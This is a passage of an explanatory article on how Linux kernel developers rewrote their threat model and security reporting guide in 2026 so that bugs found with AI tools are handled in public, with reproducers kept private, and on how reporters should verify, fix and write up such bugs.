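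GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in 5 of its 18 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus found it in 1 of 18, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, never found it. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but gives the technical name of Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result may understate what Anthropic's public models could do at the time. None of the three models found the kernel bug, a flaw in how programs wait for one another, although the file they searched was only 518 lines long.

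Someone who found that bug with Mythos in early 2026 would have had good reason to think few others knew about it. So might a researcher with an unusual method, such as testing on rare hardware and using AI only to interpret the results. But this advantage may not last, because other models improve. Researchers also can't check whether they have it, since there is no list of bugs that others have found but not reported.

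In their failed attempts, the models still proposed 53 bugs in all, and on the kernel task their suggestions centred on a different function from the one with the known flaw. When several people's models make the same plausible mistake, maintainers can receive duplicate reports of a bug that doesn't exist.

### Hosted and local models

Kroah-Hartman also warns against sharing private information with hosted models, which run on a company's servers and receive users' code over the internet. In the slides for *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, he calls these models "public" and says any bug found with one "will be seen by others". He advises people never to upload non-public information and to run open models locally, on their own computers, which "keeps everything private". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*,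 Kroah-Hartman looks for kernel bugs with his own system, the "Clanker T1000", which runs on a desktop computer.

The slides give no evidence for the warning. It could mean that information about a bug might leak from one user of a hosted model to another, or that other users might find the bug themselves.

Stanley wrote that companies running hosted models add users' prompts and results to their training data, which could make it easier for later users of the same service to find the same information. His own developers were already using such services to write fixes for bugs under embargo. The day after starting the discussion, he passed on several objections from colleagues, including that some business contracts promise to keep one customer's information away from others. Another was that new data took about six months to reach a model, much longer than the 90 days his projects keep a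 bug secret. Dahlman made the same point about timing and doubted that companies were sharing stored data between customers in the meantime.

Leaks through training are a poor explanation for the kernel's duplicate reports, because the second report often arrives within days, far too soon for a new model to have been trained on the first. Neither Stanley nor Kroah-Hartman's slides give an example of a bug that reached another user through training.

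Information can also leak through the software around the model, which Dahlman thought was probably the greater risk. He quoted a statement from the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, that its AI agent could read files without asking for confirmation. The advice not to upload secrets is therefore a sensible way to protect information even if training is slow, but it is little help in judging whether someone else already knows of the bug.

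Independent discovery is much better supported, but it doesn't depend on where the model runs. Kroah-Hartman describes local models in his own slides as "good enough" to find almost all issues. If they are, an attacker can find the same bugs on a desktop computer. Tarreau (2026) argued that a determined researcher could run a small model several times and help it dig further, and that bigger models "just find faster".

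The results from Simecek and colleagues partly support this. Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, the small model that Dahlman had imagined running on a Mac Mini, found 50 of the 95 bugs. The best downloadable model found 62, only three fewer than the best hosted one. Running each model three more times added 12 to 20 bugs per model. But none of the ten models tested found the remaining 11 bugs in any of the 40 runs, so Tarreau's claim doesn't hold for every bug, at least with small models.

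Stanley's colleagues also objected that hosted models were slow and expensive. They argued that saying anyone could find a bug with one was like saying anyone could find any bug with enough time and money. That is true, but the amount of money matters. In his slides on the security process, Kroah-Hartman cites an unnamed person's search of 200 targets, which took three days, cost $10,000 and produced 108 verified critical findings. That is about $93 per finding, which many researchers and most criminals could afford.

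## Deciding whether a kernel bug is a security bug

An AI search can find a real bug that is no use to an attacker. Tarreau thought people sent so many ordinary bugs to the security team because they didn't know the kernel's threat model, meaning what the kernel protects, against whom, and what it leaves to others. Before May 2026, the Linux kernel documentation, including the reporting guide, offered little guidance on this beyond the rule that a bug nobody can reproduce is not a security bug.

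Tarreau's first attempt, in late April, was one long paragraph listing what doesn't count as a security bug. Its general rule excluded any bug that requires the reporter "to first undermine the system they are attacking". Kroah-Hartman suggested moving the details to a separate file that subsystem maintainers could extend. Tarreau worried that nobody would open it. Kroah-Hartman replied that AI tools are good at following links, and Tarreau asked him to remember "the minority of humble humans still sending honest reports".

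Tarreau posted a draft on 1 May, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, sent the finished version to Torvalds in mid-May. In the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'* (2026), Corbet explained that he was sending it quickly on "the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it.

### What the kernel's developers promise

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel documentation, describes two main protections. One is isolation between users. If Alice and Bob have accounts on the same machine, Alice can stop Bob from reading her files, her programs' memory, the messages those programs exchange or her network traffic.

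The other protection limits what people can do without special privileges. Linux divides the administrator's power into capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. For example, CAP_NET_ADMIN lets its holder change the network configuration, and CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets its holder watch other users' processes. A user with no elevated capabilities should not be able to change the kernel's memory, acquire new capabilities or crash the machine. Tarreau's text originally mentioned only CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Corbet widened the wording two days after accepting the patch because, as he noted in the Linux kernel's change history (2026), many other capabilities can confer that sort of power.

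These protections depend on the hardware working as specified. When a processor fails to keep programs apart, the developers usually try to limit the damage but don't guarantee that they can.

A trust boundary is a line between people or programs that the system trusts to different degrees. There is one between Alice and Bob, and another between Alice and root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. A bug crosses a boundary if it lets someone do what only a person on the other side should be able to do. For example, a bug that lets Bob read Alice's private memory crosses the boundary between them. Root can already shut the machine down, so a bug that only gives root a new way to crash it doesn't cross a boundary.

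User namespaces make it harder to judge whether a bug is a security bug. On many systems an ordinary user can create a user namespace, a kind of sandbox where that user holds every capability, but with restrictions that protect the rest of the system. Any user may therefore be able to trigger a bug that requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. Such a bug crosses a trust boundary if it lets the user escape those restrictions.

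### The test for the security list

A bug belongs on the security list if it gives an attacker a capability they shouldn't have on a correctly configured production system, is easy to exploit, and is an imminent threat to many users. "Capability" has its everyday meaning here, so reading another user's files counts even if the attacker never gains a Linux capability such as CAP_NET_ADMIN.

The test excludes some bugs that the threat model covers, because a bug can violate one of the kernel's security guarantees and still threaten almost nobody, for instance if it is in a driver for hardware that few people own. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the guide in force in late November exempts bugs from private reporting if they are in files that have one maintainer and have not changed for over a year. Tarreau had also suggested in May that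 a bug is probably not a security bug if the reporter cannot test a fix because doing so requires rare hardware or a nearly extinct network protocol.

Reporters who are unsure should write privately, because the security team "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability". This is sensible for any one report, but it means the test filters out fewer reports. People who know little about the kernel will be unsure about most of what they find, and they send many of the reports the team wants to avoid.

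The wording leaves many cases unclear, and in June Askar Safin listed some of them in a reply to Tarreau's patch. The threat model mentions giving users "a fair share" of resources, so he asked whether unfairness in the scheduler, the code that divides processor time among programs, was a security bug. Kroah-Hartman replied in the same discussion, telling Safin to use his best judgement. He confirmed that a crash caused by an unprivileged process is a security bug, but thought a process that even an administrator could not kill sounded like an ordinary bug. "This isn't a legal document," he wrote, adding that its purpose was to remove a huge number of reports that were obviously not about security.

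### What the threat model leaves out

The main exclusions are bugs that an attacker can't reach without help or can't put to practical use. Developers still want these reported and fixed, but as ordinary bugs.

| Exclusion | Example | When the bug could still count |
|---|---|---|
| Users who already have the privileges | Root crashes the kernel by writing to a privileged device | The user crosses a further boundary |
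| Crafted file-system images | Mounting a deliberately damaged disk image crashes the machine | The driver's documentation describes it as hardened against hostile input |
| Physical access | An attacker plugs in equipment that reads memory directly | The owner has configured the system to resist that attack |
| Debugging features | A fault appears only when a developer's testing option is on | The same fault occurs on a production kernel |
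| Laboratory conditions | An attacker predicts network port numbers on a completely idle machine | The attack works on a realistic, busy system |
| Bypassed hardening | An attacker learns where the kernel is in memory, which is meant to be unpredictable | Someone demonstrates an attack that uses this |

The debugging exclusion is easy to apply too widely. KASAN, a tool that detects memory errors, often exposes faults that exist even when it is off, and those faults can still be vulnerabilities. The exclusion applies to a KASAN report only if KASAN itself makes the fault possible.

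Hardening means extra defences that make a bug harder to exploit, and defeating one is usually just a step in an attack. Under the threat model, a bug that is useful only after some other violation has succeeded is a weakness, not a vulnerability. The effort needed to exploit a bug also matters. One of Tarreau's examples is building a fully working keyboard emulator to retrieve seven uninitialised bytes of memory.

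### Four invented bugs

Suppose any logged-in user can become root on the first attempt by sending a malformed request to a part of the kernel that nearly every distribution enables. This bug meets every condition for a security bug. An AI-written report might still spend half a page on ransomware and the collapse of cloud providers, when maintainers need a statement that any local user can become root and a reproducer that proves it.

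Suppose an AI tool finds that writing an oversized number to a file in debugfs, a debugging interface, crashes the kernel. The tool reports this as a denial-of-service vulnerability. The report describes the crash correctly but mistakenly leaves out who can cause it. On a normal system, only root can write to the file.

In another report, a request to the kernel returns a block of data with four unused bytes that contain leftovers from kernel memory. The AI tool rates the leak as critical because the bytes might include part of a memory address, which might reveal where the kernel is and might help someone exploit a different bug. Each step is possible, but this is an ordinary bug because the attacker can't choose which bytes come back and nobody has shown that the other bug exists. To prevent this kind of speculation, Tarreau advised people to have their tools read the threat model first.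 That should help with simple mistakes, though a tool could still misjudge who can reach the faulty code.

A flaw in an old network protocol is harder to classify. Triggering it requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, but an ordinary user can get that inside a user namespace and then crash the whole machine. The crash violates one of the kernel's guarantees, but hardly anyone uses the protocol and the attacker gains no control. The classification depends largely on whether distributions load the protocol's code automatically when a program requests it. If they do, millions of machines could be exposed even though their owners have never heard of the protocol.

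An AI tool might wrongly dismiss a networking bug after finding a check for CAP_NET_ADMIN, or wrongly call it remotely exploitable because it is in networking code. A careful reporter would run the reproducer from an ordinary account on default installations of a few distributions and list the ones that crashed. If it was still unclear whether the bug was a security bug, a private report would normally be right, but reporters must treat bugs found with AI as public.

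### Distributions that promise more

The kernel's developers ship default settings that match their threat model, but distributions have their own threat models and change them to suit, so it is hard to say what "correctly configured" means. When Safin pointed out that an ordinary user can exhaust a machine's memory under common defaults, Kroah-Hartman replied, "That's a distro problem, not a kernel problem."

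File-system images cause a sharper conflict. The kernel allows only a privileged user to mount a disk, so its developers hold the administrator responsible for what is on it. Yet several popular desktop distributions let a logged-in user mount a disk image without an administrator's password. On those systems, a crafted image can be a real way to attack the machine, even if the kernel's developers don't consider it a threat to other users. In 2023, LWN reported a related point from the developer Demi Marie Obenour, that someone might mount a malicious image on purpose to take control of a locked-down computer.

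In the discussion of Tarreau's draft, Obenour disputed Kroah-Hartman's statement that Android cared about malicious USB devices "but no one else". She said Chrome OS also cared, and probably Qubes OS, a system built around isolating programs from one another. She added that tools like Cellebrite, which extract data from phones, commonly attack the kernel through USB. She suggested sending such reports to Google's Android and Chrome OS security teams because they would fix the bugs faster.

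Tarreau preferred that those teams become co-maintainers of the code. He said that patches written in private rarely survive the maintainer's review, and that bugs tend to get fixed faster when developers treat them as ordinary bugs. Kroah-Hartman likewise wanted anyone who needed stronger protection to send patches.

Obenour's examples suggest that a bug classed as "not a kernel vulnerability" can still do harm. The USB exclusion reflects what the kernel's developers have agreed to defend, and attackers may exploit the bugs they leave out. A later revision of the threat model kept the exclusion and gave a more general reason for it. Drivers follow a specification, so problems caused by a device or disk that violates the specification count as ordinary bugs. Pogorelec reports that, under the guide, reporters should keep exploit details private if publishing them could put users at risk, even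 when the bug is outside the threat model.

### Why ordinary fixes get CVE numbers

The CVE team has to use a much broader definition because it issues CVE numbers. A vulnerability is roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It doesn't have to be easy to exploit or threaten many users. *Linux CVE assignment process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026) lists any crash that a user can trigger, any memory leak and any incorrect boundary check among the bugs that qualify.

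Even a bug that only triggers a warning can get a CVE number. The kernel normally logs a warning and carries on, but the panic_on_warn option makes it stop the machine. Kroah-Hartman says a few billion embedded systems use this option, so the team assigns a number whenever a fix removes a warning that users can trigger. On a machine without the option, the same bug may do little more than add lines to a log, and would not be well suited to the security list.

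The team doesn't assign a CVE number to every fix, despite its reputation for doing so. In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, Jones (2024) counted 863 CVE numbers for 16,514 changes in the team's early months, or about 5%. At that time, a fix got a number immediately only if all three members voted for it. By 2026, two votes were enough.

Some harmful bugs get no number. Kroah-Hartman writes that the official definition excludes data loss and file-system corruption, and that he disagrees with this. Two years earlier, his teammate Jones had included data corruption in what he looked for, so evidently even the people who decide what counts don't find the boundary obvious.

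The CVE rules and the threat model also treat crafted disk images differently. The threat model excludes them unless the driver is documented as hardened. The CVE team may assign a number if the image triggers a bug after passing fsck, a program that checks file systems for damage. In a FreeBSD forum thread, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), one commenter mocked CVE-2026-80591 because it needs corrupted data on the disk, and said an attacker who can arrange that has already won. The CVE rules allow the number if fsck misses the damage, but the bug would still not belong on the security list.

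These broad criteria make it hard for companies that run Linux to decide which fixes to install first. *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, July 2026) replies to Jan Schaumann's complaint that the "onslaught" made it infeasible to prioritise individual kernel changes. *Linux CVE workgroup* (Melotti, 2025) describes how a cloud provider that can't simply reboot its machines must choose whether to ignore a fix, copy it into an older kernel, or apply it while the machine is running. The right choice depends partly on the provider's threat model.

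Kroah-Hartman recommends installing every stable update. He says that only about ten of the CVEs in a normal week apply to a typical system, and that nobody can give a CVE a meaningful severity score without knowing how a particular user runs Linux. The security team still has to judge severity when it decides whether a bug is easy to exploit and threatens many users. This is more manageable than scoring every CVE, because the team only has to recognise the few bugs that are plainly dangerous on common systems. The CVE team would have to grade thousands of fixes for every phone, server and factory controller that runs the kernel.

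## Choosing between public and private handling

Before May 2026, someone who thought they had found a security bug in the kernel usually reported it privately, whatever tools they had used. Since then, the choice between public and private reporting has depended mainly on whether AI helped find the bug.

### From an exception to a rule

The kernel's guide already let reporters send a security bug to a public list if they had good reason to think it was public or trivial to discover, for example because a widely available scanning tool had found it and anyone could run the same scan. Tarreau's first set of patches, posted on 26 April, kept this exception and didn't extend it to AI tools. It also added a section on writing AI-assisted reports, which Kroah-Hartman called a "nice addition" in a reply the next day.

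Torvalds wanted to go further, and on 6 May he proposed to Tarreau the rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". He meant bugs that people find with more or less standard AI tools, not with "magical special hardware and nation-state level efforts". In his view, a private security list makes sense only for secret bugs, and a bug found by a mostly automated search is not secret.

Tarreau liked the idea but hoped to leave room for rare exceptions. Kroah-Hartman supported it on 8 May. His one reservation was that "having a full reproducer in public is not good". He thought people could report a bug in general terms on public lists, where the normal process worked well, especially when the report included a fix. He asked Tarreau to reword the patch accordingly.

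About an hour later Tarreau sent him a new paragraph, which required anyone who "resorted to AI assistance to identify a bug" to treat it as public. Reporters were to mention that they had a reproducer but not post it, so that maintainers could ask for it privately. Tarreau also added AI-based tools to the old exception for scanning tools. Kroah-Hartman approved the wording the next morning. Tarreau replied that he was "starting to find it complicated" to separate public from private handling in the guide, but didn't want to hold back text that could already help.

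Tarreau posted version 3 of the patches later that morning, and his list of changes summed up the new rule as "AI is public, from Linus and Greg". Corbet accepted the patches on 12 May and passed them on three days later. Torvalds merged them the same day, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026), two days before he released 7.1-rc4. The rule became official documentation nine days after it was suggested.

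In Minneapolis on 20 May, Torvalds explained the rule by saying that "100 other people" had probably found the same bug. He surely didn't mean 100 as a measurement, but an embargo can fail even if only one other person has found the bug, when that person is an attacker.

### Three versions of the rule

Tarreau had set out the new arrangement more plainly in an email on 8 May than in the guide. He wrote that reports of bugs found without AI should go to the maintainers and the security team, and that reports of AI-found bugs should go to the maintainers and public lists, always including linux-kernel, and never to the security team. He was partly trying to protect maintainers from facing reports alone. Some had never received a security report, and he thought an intimidating one written by AI could be "really painful".

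The paragraph he added to the guide required reporters to treat the bug as public but didn't list those addresses. It also avoided a problem he called a "gray zone". AI tools are good at writing the reproducers that maintainers need, but a reporter who posts publicly has to share a reproducer in a second, private message. Under the May version, reporters had to send that second message only if a maintainer asked.

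By September the guide in the Linux kernel documentation also contained instructions for AI assistants, which divided the material differently. An assistant had to list the recipients for its user as "maintainers+list for the patch, maintainers only for the report and reproducer". But the advice on reproducers a few paragraphs earlier was still written on the assumption that "the report will be posted to a public list". Under the same guide, someone who wrote the emails by hand might therefore publish the whole report, while someone who left them to an assistant would publish only the patch.

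In November, Tarreau reorganised the guide in 14 patches, which Torvalds merged before 7.4-rc5. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the largest patch only moved paragraphs and each of the others changed a single paragraph. Among other changes, the guide now required everyone to follow the division it had given to AI assistants. The fix and its description go to the public lists. The report and reproducer go privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch so that they can match it to the report.

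| Version | Fix | Report | Reproducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May | Usually private at first | Private, unless the bug was public or trivial to discover | Private, with the report |
| May | Public | Public | Private, if a maintainer asks |
| September, instructions for AI assistants | Public | Private | Private |
| November | Public, without exploit details | Private, with a pointer to the patch | Private, with the report |

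The second message that Tarreau had wanted to avoid in May became standard and now contains most of the information. Maintainers get everything they need without asking. Attackers who read the lists see the changed code and a short explanation, but not the traces and triggering conditions in a full report.

The November version also has a clearer rule on reproducers. In May, the ban on posting them applied to bugs found with AI. Rudra describes the new rule as covering any bug that could affect security, however it was found. This makes more sense, because a working attack is just as dangerous if its author never used AI.

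Someone who finds the same bug a day later is slightly worse off under the new version because they can't read the first report. They can still search the public list for the file's name, see that a fix is on its way and stop there. They might overlook the fix if its description is vague, but it is the most useful thing for them to find.

### The case for handling AI-found bugs in public

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the bug. On 8 May Tarreau argued that if one person can find a bug with a language model, someone else probably will too, and may already be using it. He had asked a model on his own computer to search all of the networking code for a certain class of bug, and without any hint from him it found one that others had recently published. He suspected that criminals had been exploiting such bugs for weeks or months.

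His test was a single search by an expert who chose what kind of bug to look for, perhaps with recent reports in mind. It is good evidence that a second person can find such a bug with little effort, but much weaker evidence of how many attackers have done so.

Jacob Bachmeyer made a more cautious argument in the oss-security discussion that Stanley had started. Maintainers can't know whether someone else has quietly found the same bug with the same tool. That person might be honest and send in a duplicate report, or might be a criminal who attacks users while the maintainers are still keeping the bug secret. Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for AI-found bugs if secrecy slows down the fix.

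A lot depends on that "if". When attackers already know about a bug, secrecy is useless, but it does harm only if it delays the fix. Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose developers need a week to review and merge a fix, and private handling adds another week, the usual maximum for an embargo. Let q be the chance that attackers already know about the bug. If they don't, let r be the chance that they notice the public patch straight away and work out how to exploit it. The expected number of days on which attackers can use the bug before the merge is then:

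- private handling: 14q
- public handling: 7(q + (1 − q)r)

Public handling leaves users less exposed when r is smaller than q / (1 − q). If there is a 25% chance that attackers already know about the bug, public handling is better as long as their chance of learning about it from the patch is less than one in three. If q is 5%, r has to be below about 5%. If q is 50% or more, public handling is never worse, even if attackers read and understand every patch. But if private handling takes no longer than public handling, it is always at least as good.

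This leaves out the time users take to install the fix, which can be much longer than either week. But it helps explain why the November guide keeps exploit details out of public messages. Keeping them out lowers r, which makes public handling the better choice for more bugs.

Nobody has published a comparison of how long the two routes take for similar kernel bugs, but there are reasons to expect the public one to be quicker. Rudra writes that several subsystems automatically test fixes posted to the lists and hold back any that fail. Sashiko, an AI patch reviewer, also checks posted fixes. A fix submitted privately misses these checks, and somebody still has to post it to the lists afterward. However, kernel embargoes are short compared with those of other projects, so dropping them will normally save a week at most.

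Public handling also saves the developers work, regardless of what attackers know. More people can review the fix, other reporters can see it, and the security team doesn't have to forward anything. Torvalds wrote on 6 May that keeping bugs out of public view "only makes them harder to deal with".

Maintainers elsewhere were reaching similar conclusions. In April Stanley had been "sorely tempted" to give up on embargoes for AI-found bugs. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, replied that the kernel's developers and the maintainers of BIND and two similar programs seemed to agree. They were all dealing with large numbers of reports and had an interest in a rule that reduced their work, but they were also best placed to see how often reports overlapped.

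### A public fix also informs attackers

Joshua Peisach raised the most direct objection on 8 May, in the discussion of Tarreau's patches. He argued that by Torvalds's reasoning, every bug in the kernel would already be public, because the source code has always been public and, in theory, the reporter could have found the bug without AI. Peisach thought that announcing a bug known to relatively few people would draw far more attention to it and give attackers more opportunities. He cited Dirty Frag, a kernel vulnerability that had just become public, with its own website but no patch.

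Tarreau replied that the extra attention hardly mattered any more, and pointed to the daily duplicate reports. He also rejected Peisach's account of Dirty Frag. He argued that the important thing was to stop people from publishing working attacks. He thought that inexperienced attackers who copy other people's code did the most damage, and that withholding reproducers would slow them down.

Peisach was right that "public" has two meanings here. It can describe a bug that anyone could find or one that everyone on a mailing list has just read about, and one duplicate a day doesn't make these equivalent. Tarreau's reply works better as an argument about who is likely to benefit. Secrecy holds skilled attackers back less because they can search for bugs themselves, while unskilled attackers need a reproducer, which they don't get under the guide.

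But AI weakens this distinction as well. Tarreau noted that AI tools are good at writing reproducers. An attacker who sees a fix on a public list can ask a model what bug it fixes and how to trigger that bug. Withholding the reproducer delays attackers somewhat, but probably less than it would have a few years ago.

Peisach also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since the kernel has a finite number of bugs. Tarreau answered that the developers regularly update the guide as circumstances change, so they didn't need to decide yet.

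ROI AI, the company that doubted the claims about duplicates, called making reports public "absurd". It argued that public reports help attackers and put developers under time pressure, when they could otherwise work at their own pace. Bachmeyer replied that keeping secrets also takes effort, and that most projects take that duty seriously. He suspected he was arguing with a "slop machine" promoting a product, and said he was replying for the human readers.

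In its next message, ROI AI took a more moderate position. "Working a change in public without going into sensitive details is reasonable," it wrote, but publishing vulnerability reports was careless. The May guide called for publishing reports. The November version combines a public fix with a private report, which is close to what ROI AI called reasonable. There is no sign that the company influenced the change, but its criticism of the May version on this point has held up well.

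### Bugs that only one person has found

Tarreau thought Torvalds's claim that AI-found bugs aren't secret was "only 99.9% true". He knew from his own searches that how a person uses an AI tool matters a lot, and that luck matters even more. When a researcher is the only person who knows about a bug, publishing the fix immediately gives attackers information they didn't have.

He considered letting reporters use the private list if they were fairly confident that nobody else had repeated their work. But he said that most of them "really think they did something exceptional", while the team had seen that "they all do the same exceptional thing". An exception based on the reporter's own opinion would have let most of these reports back onto the private list.

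Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, suggested a test to Tarreau that didn't depend on how special a reporter felt. If the reporter had built a full exploit, with or without AI, the bug should stay on the security list. Otherwise the reporter should disclose it publicly, and could include code that merely crashed the kernel. Zijlstra admitted that this might be "a very thin/short rope".

Effort is a poor basis for deciding what to keep private, because an AI tool can supply much of it. A test based on effort might also have encouraged people to build exploits just to qualify for private handling. Code that only crashes the kernel can still be harmful. If an ordinary user can run it, they can use it to take down a shared server. The developers chose the stricter option of keeping all such reproducers private.

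The final wording allows no exceptions. Reporters must treat a bug as public even though they "may have valid reasons" to believe it isn't. The developers accepted that this will be the wrong decision for a few bugs, because neither they nor the reporters can reliably tell which ones.

### Reporters who don't mention AI

The rule depends on whether a reporter used AI, which maintainers can't check. Someone who wants an embargo, perhaps to save an announcement for a conference, can leave out that AI helped and keep the chance of secrecy that an honest reporter gives up. Many people may also not mention their tools without intending to deceive, as Stenberg found with reports to curl.

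Long reports full of headings and other formatting used to be a strong hint of AI use. But the guide asks AI users to send short, plain-text reports, which are easier to read and look more like a person's work. As reporters follow that advice more closely, those who hide their use of AI become harder to spot.

It can also be unclear what counts as AI assistance. Tarreau had distinguished between a user who helps the model and a model that helps the user, but the guide doesn't. On a plain reading, a researcher who notices a crash and asks a model to explain it has used AI to help "identify" the bug, so the rule applies. It probably doesn't apply to someone who fully understood the bug before using AI to tidy up the email.

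The November version removes one reason for hiding the use of AI. Pogorelec quotes a promise that reporters who handle an AI-found bug publicly "will never be blamed for it". Security researchers normally face criticism for publishing a flaw before a fix is available, so an honest newcomer could easily worry about being blamed. The promise does not deter people who conceal their use of AI to get an embargo.

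### What "unsure" means

The May guide required people to treat AI-found bugs as public, but the next paragraph advised them to "err on the side of reporting privately" if they were unsure whether an issue qualified. Someone unsure how severe an AI-found bug was could easily conclude that they should write to the security list.

The drafting history suggests a different reading. Tarreau included the advice about being unsure in his patches of 26 April, before there was a special rule for AI. The advice then followed the description of what belongs on the security list, so "qualifies" meant "qualifies as an urgent security bug". On 8 May he inserted the AI paragraph between the two and left the advice unchanged.

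In his email that day, he treats these as separate questions. A bug that violates the threat model is a security bug whether or not AI helped find it, but if AI did help, the report is public. On this reading, the advice to report privately when unsure applies only to bugs that people found without AI. An AI user who can't tell whether a bug is serious should still report it publicly but keep the reproducer private.

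Few reporters will have read Tarreau's emails, and an AI assistant that reads only the guide may not work this out either. Tarreau knew the text was hard to follow. On 12 May he told Corbet that he disliked having the decision spread over several sections. He wanted one section on choosing between public and private handling, then another on whom to contact.

The November division makes the conflict much less important because AI users now send their reports privately in any case. The advice to report privately when unsure therefore no longer contradicts the rule, and only the fix has to be public. Pogorelec adds that reporters should never copy the security team on messages to public lists, which keeps private and public reporting separate.

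The procedure works less well for someone who has found a bug with AI but can't fix it. Under the May version, they could post a description and let others write the patch. In the November version, the public part of the process centers on a patch, although a proposed fix is still only a "welcome" addition to a report. The sensible course is probably to send the report and reproducer to the maintainers without asking for an embargo, and let one of them post the fix.

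People can also make the opposite mistake and publish something they meant to keep private. In October the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, apparently sent several unpatched kernel flaws to the public list by accident, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026).

The table applies the November rules to the main cases. "Serious" means the bug meets the test for the security list, and "ordinary" means it has no plausible effect on security.

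| Bug | Send to public lists | Send privately | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, AI-found | The fix and a description without exploit details | The report and reproducer, with a pointer to the patch | No |
| Ordinary, AI-found | The report, reproducer and fix | Nothing | No |
| Serious, found without AI | Nothing until the fix is ready for release, unless the bug is already public or trivial to discover | The report, reproducer and any proposed fix | Up to 7 days once a fix exists, exceptionally 14 |
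| Unclear whether serious, found without AI | Nothing at first | The report and reproducer | Only if the developers agree that it is a security bug |
| Unclear whether serious, AI-found | The fix and a description without exploit details | The report and reproducer, with a pointer to the patch | No |

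## Preparing and sending the report and the fix

Someone who finds a kernel bug with AI still has to write the public fix and the private report. In April 2026 Tarreau wrote that much of the security team's effort went into "begging reporters for patch proposals" or asking for patches in the normal format. Most reporters were willing to help but hadn't known that a patch would be useful. Under the current guide, reporters should do this work before sending the first email, which saves maintainers time.

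### Checking that the bug is real

The reporter first checks that the bug is still present in recent source code, either the development tree or the latest stable version. Someone who can't run that kernel can at least check that the relevant code hasn't changed since the version they tested. If everyone did this, the security team would no longer have to reply that developers fixed the bug weeks ago.

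The report needs an exact version, such as 7.4-rc5, or a commit ID, the string of letters and digits that identifies one state of the source. Pogorelec writes that under the November rules, developers won't process a report that mentions only "latest mainline" or a distribution's kernel. The mainline changes constantly, so a maintainer who opens the email a week later can't tell which code "latest" meant. A distribution's version number doesn't identify the code either, because distributions add their own patches.

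The reproducer comes next, and maintainers need it both to confirm the fault and to check that a fix removes it. They accept source code, shell scripts and lists of steps, but not compiled programs, which they would have to run without knowing what was inside. A working exploit is also welcome, and the security team promises not to release it without the reporter's consent unless it is already public.

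AI tools can often write a reproducer, but the reporter has to run it. A model can describe a convincing route to a crash but miss a check elsewhere in the kernel that prevents the crash. If the reproducer doesn't work, or the tool can't produce one, the guide tells reporters to doubt the whole finding.

The Linux kernel documentation goes further and treats a bug that nobody can reproduce as unexploitable "by definition". This is too simple, because some bugs depend on two events happening at almost the same instant, and a patient attacker may trigger one that a reporter couldn't. But it is a workable rule for sorting email, since maintainers would otherwise have to investigate every theory that a model produces.

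The report must also list the conditions the bug depends on, such as build options, system settings, permissions and timing. If it doesn't, a maintainer may run the reproducer on an ordinary machine, fail to trigger the bug and have to write back for details. Reporters must mention any changes they made to the kernel's code. A tester might add a delay to make a rare crash happen every time, and the crash may be far harder to cause without that delay.

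### Writing and testing a fix

A proposed fix is optional in an ordinary security report, but Tarreau asks people who use AI to get one from their tool and test it before reporting the bug. He says many AI tools "are actually better at writing code than evaluating it", so the patch may be more reliable than the tool's assessment of how dangerous the bug is. Even a wrong fix can save time, because it shows the maintainers where the reporter thinks the problem is.

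To test a fix, the reporter applies it, rebuilds the kernel and runs the reproducer again. This catches patches that don't compile or don't stop the crash. The maintainer still has to read the patch, because it can block the route to the bug that the reproducer takes but leave another open, or break something that the reproducer doesn't test.

The patch also needs a Fixes tag, a line naming the commit that introduced the bug. The stable team can use it to work out which older kernels need the fix. Finding that commit is a useful check on the reporter, who has to look at how the bug arose.

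Reporters who write their own fix get credit for both the discovery and the patch. If they noticed a way to avoid the bug, such as switching off a feature, they should include that too, because users can rely on it until they install the update.

### Why AI-assisted reports have to be short and plain

The guide's other requirements for AI users are mostly about readability. AI-written reports tend to run to several pages with many sections, and the affected file, version and impact can be anywhere in them. The security team has to find those details before forwarding the message. Tarreau therefore wants reports to read as if a person wrote them, with a clear summary and the critical facts at the top.

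He also wants reports without Markdown, the asterisks and hash signs that chat tools use to mark bold text and headings. Kernel developers discuss a report by quoting it in plain-text email and replying under individual lines, and the formatting is lost when they do. In November 2025 Tarreau was already complaining about "unreadable reports in gimmicky formats", and he wrote that the team could not ask developers to rely on online viewers to read them. An online viewer would also reveal the details of a confidential report to whoever runs the website.

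When describing a bug's impact, reporters have to stick to verifiable facts, such as Tarreau's example, "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN". Maintainers also have to read any speculation in a report, in case it contains something important.

Reporters who disregard these requirements risk getting no answer. The guide acknowledges that overloaded maintainers sometimes have to ignore AI-assisted reports because of their poor quality, so a badly written report of a real bug can leave users exposed. But the requirements take little effort to meet, since a reporter can ask the tool that wrote a four-page report to cut it to fifteen lines.

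### Instructions for the AI assistant

Under the September guide, people who use an AI assistant to find and report bugs must have it read the guide and the threat model. It should then follow a procedure from a separate page on coding assistants:

1. Work on an up-to-date copy of the mainline and note the commit ID.
2. Verify that the bug is real.
3. Write a fix that compiles without warnings and passes checkpatch, a script that looks for common mistakes in patches.
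4. Commit the fix with a Fixes tag.
5. Identify the maintainers with get_maintainer.pl.

The assistant must then prepare a plain-text report containing the version or commit ID, a description of the problem, the conditions that trigger it, and the reproducer "or its status". An assistant that has no working reproducer can therefore say so, which is better than inventing one.

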